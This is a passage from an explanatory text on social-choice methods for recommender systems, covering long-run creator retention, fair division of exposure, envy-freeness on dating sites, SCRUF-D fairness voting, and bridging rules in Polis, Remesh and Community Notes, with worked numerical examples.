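With two creators, a designer can compare the options by hand. Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, developed a method for larger numbers. Let r(u, c) be user *u*'s utility from creator *c*, and let x(u, c) be the share of *u*'s requests that the system sends to *c*. Each creator needs an audience of at least t(c) per period to stay. In its simplest form, with one request per user per period, the method chooses a set of creators to keep and divides the requests among them to maximise

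the sum, over all users and creators, of x(u, c) × r(u, c),

subject to three conditions:

- Each user's shares add up to 1.
- Creators outside the chosen set get no requests.
- Every creator *c* in the chosen set gets at least t(c) requests.

If requests follow the same pattern in every period, the best plan for one period under these conditions is also the best long-run plan. Every creator in the plan gets a large enough audience to stay, so the system can repeat the plan indefinitely. Another plan may do better for a while by using creators who will soon leave, but a temporary gain does not change the long-run average.

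Choosing the set of creators is the hard part, because each additional creator doubles the number of possible sets. For any given set, dividing the requests is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. One approach to choosing the set is to start with no creators and keep adding whichever one raises the total most. In the example, P1 alone gives 5.2 and P2 alone gives 4.3, so the procedure adds P1 first. Adding P2 then raises the total to 7.5.

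Mladenov and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can always reach at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the best possible total. The proof relies on each extra creator adding less when the system already has more of them. For their main experiments they used a faster method, which solves a linear programme that can keep a fraction of a creator, then rounds each fraction to either keeping or dropping the creator. In early tests this did about as well as adding creators one at a time.

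They compared this method with a standard recommender that always picks the best immediate match. In the first simulations, users and creators had positions in a two-dimensional space of topics. Utility fell as the distance between a user and a creator grew, so the highest possible utility was zero.

| Simulated topics | Method | Average welfare | Creators who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally popular | Best match now | −2.41 | 43.8 |
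| Equally popular | Long-run matching | −1.23 | 48.0 |
| Some popular, some niche | Best match now | −5.68 | 34.4 |
| Some popular, some niche | Long-run matching | −3.40 | 42.0 |

Long-run matching also kept more creators and raised average utility in simulations built from film ratings and from Twitter's follower network. More creators stayed because users are worse off when a favourite leaves, even though the formula does not reward variety directly. But some of the best-served users had lower utility.

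These results depend on strong assumptions. The simulated system has complete information about everyone's tastes and every creator's threshold. No new creators replace those who leave, and existing creators can only stay or go, whereas real creators may also post less or adapt their content to the ranking.

### Which users bear the cost

In the example above, the utilitarian sum and maximin both favour keeping P2. They give different answers if the users who prefer P1 have more to lose. Suppose each of those five users gets 3.0 from P1 and 0.5 from P2, and the other three users' utilities stay the same. The table compares three long-run plans, with utilities averaged over time. *Regret* is how much less a user gets than under a policy designed for that user alone.

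| Plan | Total | Worst-off user | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let P2 leave | 15.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Keep P2 by always sending the same user | 15.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Keep P2 by having the five users take turns | 15.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The total is 0.1 higher if P2 leaves, although three users then get almost nothing. Under maximin, it is better to keep P2, and taking turns is the best way to do it. Each of the five users then sees P2 one time in five and still averages 2.5.

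Maximin can greatly reduce total value, because it ignores how much everyone else loses. If the five users got 30 from P1 instead of 3, maximin would still choose P2, even though P2's total would be 123.5 and P1's would be 150.6.

Mladenov and colleagues offer a compromise, which is to subtract a penalty from the total:

total − λ × largest regret,

where the designer chooses λ. With λ = 1, the three plans in the table score 14.8, 13.0 and 15.0, so taking turns wins. If λ is below one third, letting P2 leave wins. The penalty can matter because maximising the total sometimes concentrates the losses on one person. In a case that Mladenov and colleagues constructed, raising the total by a small amount ε increases the largest regret from ε to 8ε.

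Their simulations suggest that the conflict is milder when each further recommendation matters less to users than the last. The system can then use the less important requests to support small creators. When the value of further recommendations fell most steeply, the largest regret was 40% of average welfare and about 47 creators stayed. When all recommendations counted equally, the figures were 60% and about 34.

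### Comparing one user's gain with another's loss

The most common objection to maximising the sum is that it requires interpersonal comparisons. The 0.1 that u gives up and the 0.8 that another user keeps are comparable only if both are in the same unit, and Instagram's data on likes give reason to doubt that they are.

How much this matters depends on the case. In the first example, keeping P2 means a loss of 0.1 for u but prevents a combined loss of 2.4 for the other three users. The sum would give the wrong answer only if u's units were worth more than 24 times as much as theirs. In the second example, the loss is 2.5 and the gain is 2.4, so an error of just over 4% in the relative units could reverse the result. A designer can calculate this margin before relying on a total.

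The objection to comparing utilities between people also applies to maximin, which requires judging whether one user's 0.2 is worse than another's 0.5. Nash welfare multiplies utilities together, so it allows each person's utility to have a different unit.

Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that recommenders already estimate numerical preferences and need numbers to average over uncertain outcomes, and that treating the numbers as comparable makes optimisation much easier. They leave open how much generality this loses. They explain why a system needs numbers for each user, but not why one user's numbers should be in the same unit as another's.

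If utilities are comparable, there are formal arguments for adding them up. One is Pennock and colleagues' result about weighted averages. In another, from 1955, the economist John Harsanyi showed that if the members of a group and the group itself all follow the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Neither result determines the weights, so the designer still has to decide how much a unit of each person's utility counts.

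### Why it is hard without payments

Money makes mechanism design easier. It gives people a common unit for expressing how much they want something, and it makes exaggeration costly, because those who ask for more have to pay more. Advertising auctions rely on both advantages. Recommenders for posts, videos and other content often lack them because they cannot use payments between the platform and creators.

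Suppose the platform asks creators how many users they need, and P2 could in fact manage with three. With the utilities from the first example, there are three possible reports to consider:

- **Three users:** everyone gets their favourite, both creators stay, and the total is 7.6 in every period.
- **Four users:** the system also sends u to P2, and the total falls to 7.5.
- **Five users:** the creators appear to need nine users between them, but there are only eight, so the system drops P2.

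P2 does best by exaggerating a little. If the platform could charge for the extra user, P2 would ask for u only if u were worth the price. Without payments, only the risk of asking for too much deters P2 from exaggerating.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out a general solution to this kind of problem. Boutilier and colleagues think it may matter less in practice than Arrow's theorem, because successful misreporting can take a lot of information and computation and often has little effect on the outcome. In the example, P2 has to know how many users P1 needs.

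The platform could instead estimate thresholds from the audiences creators had when they left. But this requires data on creators with small audiences, so the platform may have to lose some creators to learn how to keep others. The data may also not show why a creator left, which matters because someone who believes there is no audience for their work needs different help from someone who believes competitors are better.

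## The case for dividing attention fairly

Long-run matching protects a small creator only if users would be worse off without that creator's work. Many researchers argue that creators have claims of their own. Exposure, the share of users' attention that a ranking gives to an item or its creator, affects whether a musician finds listeners or a job seeker's profile reaches an employer. Users can have similar claims, for instance when a system serves most people well but a minority badly.

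These claims can have different grounds. Aird, Farastu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice*, take a list of four from the economist Hervé Moulin. They apply it to Kiva, a non-profit website where people lend small sums to borrowers, mostly in developing countries:

- **Outside rules:** fair-lending law might require the site to show men and women in proportion to their numbers among borrowers.
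- **Compensation:** lenders avoid loans with long repayment periods, so these loans may need extra exposure.
- **Reward:** loans to large cooperatives do a lot for local development, so they may deserve promotion.
- **Fitness:** risky loans should go to lenders who can tolerate the risk.

A list has room for only a few loans, so these grounds can conflict.

### Dividing 1,000 impressions

An impression is one showing of an item to a user. Suppose a platform has 1,000 impressions to divide between two creators, A and B. Users click on A's work 10% of the time and on B's 5% of the time, and each creator's utility is the number of clicks they get. If A receives x impressions, A gets 0.1x clicks and B gets 0.05 × (1,000 − x).

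| Rule | Impressions for A | Impressions for B | A's clicks | B's clicks | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Nash welfare | 500 | 500 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Maximin | 333 | 667 | 33 | 33 | 67 |

Maximizing total clicks gives A every impression, because moving an impression from B to A always adds 0.05 clicks. Nash welfare multiplies the two creators' clicks. If A gets x of the 1,000 impressions, the product is 0.005 × x × (1,000 − x), which is largest when each creator gets 500. Maximin raises the lower click count until the two are equal, so B gets more impressions to make up for its lower click rate.

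Doubling A's click rate would double the product for every split, so the best split under Nash welfare would stay the same. This is why the rule works even if a click is worth more to one creator than to the other. But it also means that the split can stay the same however little users want a creator's work. If only 0.1% of users clicked on B's work, B would still get 500 impressions and receive half a click. Maximin would do even worse, because it would give A about 10 impressions and B the other 990, and each creator would get about one click.

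### Envy between creators

In a ranked list, exposure depends on position. Researchers usually assume that a user looks at position *k* with some probability e(k). A common choice is e(k) = 1/k, so that everyone looks at the first item, half look at the second and a third look at the third. The system may also vary the order at random. An item's exposure is then

the sum, over all users and positions, of e(k) × P(the item is in position *k* for that user).

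Many methods give each item exposure in proportion to its relevance, meaning how much users want it. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, object that nobody has justified this rule, and that exposure in proportion to the square of relevance would be no harder to defend. They also point out that exposure to the wrong audience is worth little. For example, a hiring site could give men and women equal exposure while showing men to employers with high-paying jobs and women to employers with low-paying ones.

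They therefore measure what each item gains from the ranking, such as its expected clicks, and propose three conditions:

- **Envy-freeness:** no item would get more clicks in another item's positions than in its own.
- **Dominance over uniform ranking:** every item gets at least as many clicks as it would if the system ordered all items at random, and at least one gets more.
- **Pareto optimality:** no other ranking gives one item more clicks without giving another fewer.

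Their example has two users and two items, and each user sees only the top item. The first user clicks on item 1 with probability 0.8 and on item 2 with probability 0.3. The second user's probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4.

| Ranking | Clicks for item 1 | Clicks for item 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Exposure in proportion to relevance | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Nash welfare | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
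| Random order | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Proportional exposure shows item 1 to the first user every time and to the second user 30% of the time. Item 2 would get 0.42 clicks in item 1's positions, more than it gets in its own, so there is envy. Item 2 also gets fewer clicks than it would under a random order, although the method is supposed to protect it. Nash welfare shows each user a different item and meets all three conditions. Users lose little here because the second user likes item 2 almost as much as item 1, whereas in the example with 1,000 impressions users were twice as likely to click on A's work as on B's.

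Saito and Joachims prove that maximising Nash welfare always meets the three conditions when only the top position counts. For longer lists, the result is still Pareto optimal, and it nearly meets the other two conditions if every item has enough others that each user finds about equally relevant. This is plausible in a large catalogue of pop songs but less so for unusual work. The calculation is efficient because maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, a standard type of optimisation problem.

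They also ran simulations with 100 users, 50 items and five visible positions. When popularity differed most between items, ranking for the highest total left 80% of items with at least 10% fewer clicks than a random order would have given them. Proportional exposure did this to 40% of items and Nash welfare to almost none. But Nash welfare lost more user utility as the differences in popularity grew.

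A designer can reduce this loss by raising each item's clicks to a power that grows with its relevance before multiplying. In one version, the power is the item's total relevance across users. This version cut envy by more than 40% compared with proportional exposure, and user utility was at most about 4% lower. However, it has no general guarantee. It would give A 667 of the 1,000 impressions and B 333, which leaves B with 17 clicks instead of the 25 it would get from an equal split.

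### Lorenz dominance

Envy-freeness compares creators with each other. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) focuses instead on how well off the worst-off users and creators are. Its main tool is the generalized Lorenz curve, which plots the running total of people's utilities, starting with the worst off.

The three friends choosing a film rated film X at 9, 9 and 1 and film Y at 6, 6 and 6. Suppose they rate a third film, Z, at 10, 6 and 2.

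| Film | Worst-off friend | Worst-off two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 10 | 19 |
| Y | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Z | 2 | 8 | 18 |

One option *Lorenz-dominates* another if its running total is at least as high at every point and higher somewhere. Film Y dominates film Z because it has the same total, divided more evenly. Pareto optimality alone could not rule out Z, because the first friend likes it best. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, so choosing between them still means judging how much the worst-off friend should count.

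A recommender has one curve for users and another for creators. Do and colleagues call a set of rankings *Lorenz-efficient* if no other set raises either curve at any point without lowering one of them somewhere else. They treat this as the minimum that fairness requires. To find such rankings, they maximise

(1 − w) × (sum of f(u) over users) + w × (sum of f(u) over creators).

Here u is a person's utility, w is the weight on creators, and f depends on a number α that the designer chooses:

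- f(u) = u^α if α is positive
- f(u) = log u if α is 0
- f(u) = −u^α if α is negative

When α is below 1, an extra unit of utility adds more to the score if it goes to someone who has little. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) explains that maximising such a function redistributes utility optimally from the better-off to the worse-off at every level of average utility. Do and colleagues prove that the result is Lorenz-efficient for every α below 1 and every w strictly between 0 and 1. Users and creators can have different values of α.

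The three rules in the first table are special cases. Setting α = 1 gives the sum, α = 0 gives Nash welfare, and very negative values approach maximin. Values in between give compromises. With α = 0.5, A gets 667 of the 1,000 impressions, and with α = −1, A gets 414.

In each round of the calculation, the system adds a bonus to every item's score, with a larger bonus for creators who have had little exposure so far. It also gives relevance more weight for users whom the current rankings serve badly. It then sorts each user's list by the adjusted scores and mixes the new order into the average of the earlier ones.

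A system that instead maximizes total user utility minus a penalty for inequality can reduce inequality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone. Do and colleagues construct cases where a penalty for departing from proportional exposure lowers users' utility and also makes exposure less equal. In another case, pursuing strict equality on a dating site leaves everyone with no matches.

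They tested their method on the listening histories of about 1,900 users of the music site Last.fm, with the 2,500 most-played items. Where exposure was fairly equal, it gave users more total utility than three other methods at the same level of inequality, as measured by the Gini index, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. When they measured inequality by the standard deviation instead, a method that directly penalises the standard deviation did best.

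Helping the worst-off can greatly reduce total utility. In a test on 13,000 Twitter users, the system recommended people who were likely to follow each other. Lowering α from 1 to −5 raised the combined utility of the worst-off tenth from 120 to 280 but cut total utility from about 17,000 to 6,400, a loss of about 66 units for each unit the worst-off tenth gained. Few people would accept that trade-off, which is a reason to choose α case by case.

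The method also depends on comparing utility between users, as Do and colleagues acknowledge, so a user who rarely gives likes may appear badly served even if they are not. Setting α to 0, as in Nash welfare, avoids this problem.

### Matches and envy on dating sites

On a dating site, the people who read the recommendation lists also appear in them. Tomita and Yokoyama (2025) studied this case in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*. In their model, everyone on each side of the site gets a ranked list of people on the other side. The chance that one person applies to another is the first person's predicted interest multiplied by the chance that they look at that position in the list. A match requires both people to apply. Each person's utility is their expected number of matches, and a person envies someone on the same side if they would expect more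 matches with that person's positions in the other side's lists.

Tomita and Yokoyama compared lists that maximise the total number of matches with lists that maximise Nash welfare on each side. Both problems are hard to solve exactly, because the value of appearing in someone's list depends on whether that person also appears in yours. So their algorithm alternates between the two sides, improving one side's lists while holding the other's fixed, until the lists stop changing.

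The simulations had 75 people on one side and 50 on the other, with ten random draws for each setting. A *popularity gap* of 0 means tastes are purely individual, and a gap of 1 means everyone agrees on who is most attractive. There are 8,000 possible envious pairs.

| Popularity gap | Matches, highest total | Envious pairs | Matches, Nash welfare | Envious pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136.4 | 21 | 136.0 | 0.1 |
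| 0.4 | 107.9 | 84 | 105.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 97.6 | 738 | 92.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 90.5 | 2,465 | 79.6 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 79.5 | 3,877 | 71.3 | 2.5 |

Removing almost all envy reduces matches by 0.3% when tastes are individual, and by 12% with a gap of 0.8. The more people agree about who is attractive, the more others would gain from having a popular person's place in the lists, and the more matches are lost when the system shares those places out.

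They also used data on 200 men and 200 women from a Japanese dating service, chosen because they had interacted relatively often. The system estimated each person's interest in the others from past likes and rejections.

| How the system orders the lists | Expected matches | Envious pairs |
|---|---|---|
| By the reader's own predicted interest | 60.1 | 4,511 |
| By predicted mutual interest | 106.0 | 1,373 |
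| To maximise total matches | 111.4 | 765 |
| By repeatedly finding the best set of couples | 96.8 | 246 |
| To maximise Nash welfare | 90.4 | 45 |

Maximizing Nash welfare gave 19% fewer matches than maximizing total matches, but removed 94% of the envy. Showing people whoever they would like most, as an ordinary recommender does (first row), produced far fewer matches and far more envy than either method. A site therefore faces a trade-off between matches and envy only once it stops recommending this way.

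Intermediate settings can reduce envy with little loss of matches. With a faster, approximate version of the algorithm, lowering α from 1 to 0.6 reduced expected matches from 96.6 to 95.3 and envious pairs from 3,634 to 548.

All these matches are predictions from a model with fixed preferences, and nobody has tested the method on a live dating site. Counting envious pairs also treats someone who would gain a hundredth of a match from a swap the same as someone who would gain a whole match.

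### Is envy the right test?

Aird and colleagues argue that envy-freeness makes sense only when people value the same things, and users of personalised feeds often don't. A listener who loves only medieval church music might get a list of bad pop songs and still envy no one, because other people's lists contain pop songs too. The system would pass the envy-freeness test while serving this listener very badly. Aird and colleagues add that the test cannot be used to compare parties who want different kinds of benefit, such as a lender who wants a suitable loan and a borrower who wants funding.

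Envy-freeness can apply to people with different tastes, because each person judges other people's lists by their own preferences. The first objection therefore goes too far if it means that envy-freeness requires shared tastes. Tomita and Yokoyama mention earlier work that proposed envy-freeness for groups with different tastes. But the example does show that a system can pass the test and still serve someone badly. For instance, a random order is always envy-free.

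The objection is weaker for creators, because they compete for the same positions. If the fans of a church choir see only pop songs, other creators hold the positions the choir wants, and the choir may well envy one of them. But if a thousand pop acts share those positions, each may have too small a share for the choir to envy.

Other conditions can catch problems that envy-freeness misses. Saito and Joachims's second condition, that everyone do better than under a random order, would rule out some of the worst cases, although they did not propose it in response to this objection. It protects the church music fan only weakly, because a random list from a large catalogue contains almost no church music. If utilities are comparable between people, Lorenz curves would show the problem, because they directly measure how well the system serves the worst-off.

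### SCRUF-D: a vote between fairness goals

A platform may have several fairness goals that need different tests. SCRUF-D, a system developed by Aird and colleagues, including Robin Burke and Nicholas Mattei, represents each goal with a software agent. Each agent can rate how fair recent recommendations have been to its group, estimate how open a user is to that group's items, and score items. When a user arrives, an *allocation* step chooses which agents take part. An *aggregation* step then combines their rankings with the ordinary recommender's ranking.

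In their example, a system lists three of six loans on Kiva. One agent promotes health loans and another promotes loans to Africa. The system gives the recommender a weight of 0.75 and the chosen agent a weight of 0.25.

| Loan | Predicted rating | Score with health agent | Score with Africa agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: farming, Africa | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2: health, Africa | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3: clothing, Middle East | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
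| 4: clothing, Central America | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 5: health, Central America | 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.225 |
| 6: clothing, Middle East | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The first user has mostly lent to Central America and the Middle East, so the system is more likely to choose the health agent than the Africa agent. With the health agent, loan 5 moves from joint third place to first, followed by loans 6 and 4. No African loan appears, so the Africa agent's fairness rating falls. When a second user with the same tastes arrives, the system chooses the Africa agent, and the list becomes loan 6, loan 4 and one of the two African loans. If all agents are satisfied when a third user arrives, that user gets the recommender's own list.

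Aird and colleagues compared three allocation methods. *Least fair* picks the agent with the lowest fairness rating and ignores the user's tastes. The *lottery* picks one agent at random, with better odds for agents that have a low fairness rating and suit the user. The *weighted* method includes all agents and weights their votes by those same odds.

They combined these with four aggregation rules. Rescoring adds up weighted scores, as in the example, and the Borda count uses only the rankings. Copeland's rule gives an item a point for each item it beats by majority vote. Ranked pairs goes through the majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would create a cycle.

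They tested the combinations on two datasets. In MovieLens, 6,040 users gave about a million ratings to 3,900 films. The goals were for 28% of recommendations to be non-English films and 12% to be films with female writers or directors. The Kiva data covers 4,005 lenders and 2,673 groups of similar loans. The goals were 20% for large loans, which made up about 4% of the total, and 30% for loans from the 16 countries where borrowers had the most trouble getting funded.

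The table shows some of the results. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when items the user chose appear near the top of the list. A value of 1 for a goal means the system reached the target. Multi-FR is an earlier method that plans all users' lists at once.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Recommender alone | 0.0331 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Films | Lottery, rescoring | 0.0327 | 1.10 | 0.31 |
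| Films | Weighted, ranked pairs | 0.0316 | 1.19 | 0.39 |
| Films | Multi-FR | 0.0076 | 1.08 | 1.72 |
| Loans | Recommender alone | 0.0074 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Loans | Lottery, rescoring | 0.0089 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Loans | Weighted, ranked pairs | 0.0090 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Loans | Multi-FR | 0.0262 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

For films, SCRUF-D more than met the goal for non-English films but reached at most 40% of the goal for films by women, when accuracy could fall by no more than 5%. For loans, nearly every combination met both goals, and accuracy rose slightly. But the recommender was poor to begin with. Multi-FR, which makes its own recommendations, was about three times as accurate on the loan data. With a better recommender, meeting the fairness goals might have reduced accuracy.

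Some voting rules work badly when the allocation step picks only one agent, because the only voters are then that agent and the recommender. Under Copeland's rule and ranked pairs, whichever has more weight wins every comparison, so the system cannot balance the two, however finely the designer adjusts the weights.

A follow-up, *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (Aird, Štefancová and colleagues, 2024), gave each of three agents a different definition of fairness. For loans, one agent wanted a large loan near the top of each list. Another wanted countries with low funding rates to get as much value from their positions in the lists as other countries, allowing for how many loans each group had. The third wanted 20% of recommendations to come from sectors that lenders neglect. Rescoring did best on both films and loans. On loans it scored above 0.9 out of 1 on a combined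 measure of fairness, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. The Borda count preserved accuracy but improved fairness least. A likely reason is that rescoring uses the size of the gaps between predicted ratings, so it can promote an item when the user is predicted to like it almost as much as the items it moves past.

SCRUF-D may also divide the burden unfairly among users. The lottery and the weighted method favour agents that suit the user, so people with narrow tastes keep fully personalised lists while more open-minded people see most of the promoted items. Aird and colleagues suggest that a platform could require a minimum contribution from everyone. They also acknowledge that the system cannot distinguish fair goals from unfair ones, so the results depend on who chooses the goals. They think this choice should involve consulting the people affected.

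### Voting on job recommendations

*From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar vote for job sites. One agent ranks matches between candidates and jobs by the candidate's skills and preferences, and a second ranks them by how well the candidate fits the employer's needs. A third represents the regulator and promotes matches that help groups at risk of discrimination. A voting rule combines the three rankings. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) outlines a more general version in which language models can act as the agents.

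The regulator's agent relies on an earlier audit of how the site builds its profiles, because no voting rule can correct a profile that leaves out half of someone's skills. For example, the audit might replace gendered words in an interview transcript and check whether the software still finds the same skills. The site has to correct serious errors before it recommends any jobs to the candidate. Smaller patterns of bias help determine the agent's fairness thresholds.

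If three agents had equal votes, the employer's and regulator's agents could together outvote the candidate's agent on which jobs the candidate sees. SCRUF-D avoids this by giving the recommender a weight of its own. Forster and colleagues partly address it by letting the regulator's agent reorder only jobs that are relevant and attainable for the candidate. With three voters, majority cycles are also possible.

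They have not chosen a voting rule or tested the complete system. If a result crosses a fairness threshold, the site would try other weights or another voting rule before releasing the list. The thresholds could then matter more than the vote, since the site would keep making changes until a result passed. Deciding who sets the thresholds is therefore important, particularly as the European Union's AI Act may class recruitment systems as high-risk.

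## The case for ranking by agreement across opposed groups

Bridging means ranking an item higher when people who usually disagree both approve of it. The best-known example is Community Notes, a programme on X in which volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts. X shows a note to everyone only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. Polis and Remesh, two online platforms for public consultation, use simpler bridging rules to find statements that opposing groups both accept.

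### Why support from both sides counts for more

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a small pilot called Birdwatch, and at first a note passed if 84% of its raters found it helpful. Baxter, Coleman and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Making of Community Notes* why they replaced this rule. They wanted notes that people across the political spectrum would find helpful, and a simple vote count is easy to manipulate when the code and data are public. A supermajority can also come entirely from one side. If 90 of 100 raters share a political view and 84 of them like a note, it passes with no support from the other ten.

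Ranking by engagement can favour one side in the same way. X's feed formula rewards replies whether they are friendly or hostile, so a post that one side loves and the other attacks can score well on both likes and replies.

The designers' main argument is that agreement between opponents is evidence of quality. People may call a note helpful because it is accurate or because it embarrasses someone they dislike, but partisanship can't easily explain approval from both sides. Baxter, who led the work on the algorithm, says that people who have often disagreed tend to agree on a note only when it is very accurate. There is some evidence for this. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. But the study covers only one topic and does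 not show that a simple vote would have done worse.

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) argue more broadly in *Bridging Systems* that creators have an incentive to be divisive, because they can gain attention while society bears the harm. Ranking by bridging would instead reward work that helps people understand and trust those they disagree with. Ovadya and Thorburn leave open how much engagement a platform would lose, and say the effects on society still need a lot of research.

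Both arguments are weaker for items that only one group has reason to want. A warning about a danger to a small minority, or a song for fans of one genre, can be very valuable without any support from outsiders. A feed ranked by bridging alone would rank such items too low, so bridging makes more sense as one part of each item's score.

### Polis and Remesh

On Polis, people submit comments on a policy question and vote on whether they agree with other people's comments. The system then ranks the comments in four steps:

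1. It fills in each missing vote with the comment's average.
2. It places the participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together.
3. It divides them into a few groups according to their positions on the map.
4. It multiplies each comment's approval rates across the groups.

Remesh usually uses groups that the organisers define in advance, and it ranks each comment by its lowest approval rate in any group. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues used this rule with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025). The Polis rule resembles Nash welfare and the Remesh rule resembles maximin, with groups in place of individuals and approval rates in place of utilities.

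*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two rules can disagree even when total support is the same. In its example, 100 voters form groups of 70 and 30, and 60 of them approve of a comment.

| Approvals from each group | Rate in group of 70 | Rate in group of 30 | Lowest rate (Remesh) | Product (Polis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 and 18 | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
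| 30 and 30 | 43% | 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

For a fixed total number of approvals, the lowest rate peaks when both groups approve at the same rate. The product peaks when both groups give the same number of approvals, because it is proportional to the number of pairs of approvers from opposite groups. The first row has 42 × 18 = 756 such pairs, and the second has 30 × 30 = 900.

The lowest rate gives the more natural answer here for finding common ground. The comment with 30 approvals from each group lacks the support of 40 of the 70 people in the larger group, yet the Polis rule ranks it above one that most people in both groups support. The product makes more sense if the aim is to connect as many people as possible with someone on the other side.

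### Averaging over many divisions

Blair and colleagues object that both platforms rely on a single division of the voters. People who agree about taxes may disagree about policing, so a comment that bridges one division may not bridge the other. Blair and colleagues therefore use every comment to divide the voters into those who approve of it and those who do not. A comment's bridging score is its average score over all these divisions.

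For example, suppose voters 1 to 4 out of six approve of comment *x*, and voters 1 and 5 approve of comment *y*. Half of the two supporters of *y* approve of *x*, as do three-quarters of the other four voters. For this division, the lower approval rate for *x* is 0.5, and the product of the two rates is 0.375. With more comments, the system repeats the calculation for each one and takes the average.

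They prove that a bridging score must have this form if, and only if, it satisfies three axioms:

- **Election additivity:** if the comments are divided into two batches, the overall score is the average of the scores from each batch, weighted by the number of comments in it.
- **Anonymity:** it does not matter which voter is which.
- **Homogeneity:** replacing every voter with the same number of identical copies does not change any score.

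Applying additivity repeatedly breaks the overall score into an average of scores against one comment at a time. Anonymity means that each of these scores depends only on how many voters approve of both comments, only the first, only the second, or neither. Homogeneity means that only the proportions of these voters matter, and those proportions are equivalent to the group sizes and approval rates.

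Anonymity and homogeneity are hard to object to, but additivity comes close to assuming the conclusion. A designer might care most about the division that a comment bridges worst. Scoring comments by that division alone would violate additivity, because the score would be a minimum across divisions rather than an average.

The axioms also leave open how to score each division. The Polis product is hard to compare between divisions because it ignores group sizes. A comment with 30 approvals from each group scores 0.43 if the groups have 70 and 30 members, but 0.36 if they have 50 each. Blair and colleagues propose dividing each group's approvals by the total number of voters, multiplying the two shares together, and multiplying the result by four so that scores run from 0 to 1. This gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.36 in both cases. They call the resulting measure *pairwise disagreement* because it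 is proportional to the total disagreement between pairs of people who approve of the comment. A pair's disagreement is the share of all comments on which they differ.

For designers who prefer equal approval rates, they propose a family of averages with a parameter *p*. Setting *p* = 1 gives the overall approval rate, and lowering *p* moves the score closer to the lowest rate. In this respect, *p* works much like α in the rules for dividing exposure.

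The choice of division can greatly affect the ranking. In a survey on the 2007 French presidential election, people could approve of as many of the 12 candidates as they liked. François Bayrou, a centrist with 47% approval, ranked first under both pairwise disagreement and the averaged lowest rate. The Polis method ranked him eleventh because of how it happened to group the voters.

The Polis method is also less reliable when votes are missing, and about 85% of the possible votes are missing in a typical Polis conversation. Blair and colleagues removed votes from the French data in a way that imitates how Polis chooses which comments to show. With few votes left, the Polis ranking was negatively correlated with the ranking from the full data, while the averaged measures stayed stable.

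In a Polis conversation about a $15 minimum wage in Seattle, each method chose a different comment:

| Method | Top comment, in summary | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise disagreement | Income inequality needs action, and this is a good if imperfect start | 72% |
| Averaged lowest rate | No business should pay less than a livable wage | 63% |
| Polis | Customers will have to pay more and may go out less | 59% |

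There is no independent measure of which comment bridges best. The most popular comment is also the vaguest, which points to a weakness of all these rules. They ignore content, so a platitude that everyone accepts gets a very high score. Averaging also gives a division ten times the weight when ten near-identical comments produce it. Blair and colleagues suggest giving less weight to divisions based on empty or off-topic comments, but someone would have to decide which comments those are.

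### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes does not divide people into groups. Contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and X fits a model to all the ratings. The model predicts rater *u*'s rating of note *n* as

μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i(u) is how generous the rater is, and i(n) is the note's general helpfulness. The terms f(u) and f(n) are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. X never asks raters about their politics, so the model infers the scale from who agrees with whom.

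According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the main model publishes a note if i(n) is at least 0.40, f(n) is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes further checks, such as having sufficiently more helpful than unhelpful ratings. X recalculates the scores every hour and locks a note's status after two weeks.

As an invented example, suppose μ + i(u) is 0.3 for every rater, and f(u) is 1 for 80% of raters and −1 for the rest.

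| | Rating from the 80% | Rating from the 20% | Average rating | i(n) | f(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Note B | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Note B has the higher average rating, but the model attributes part of its support to viewpoint, so only note A reaches 0.40.

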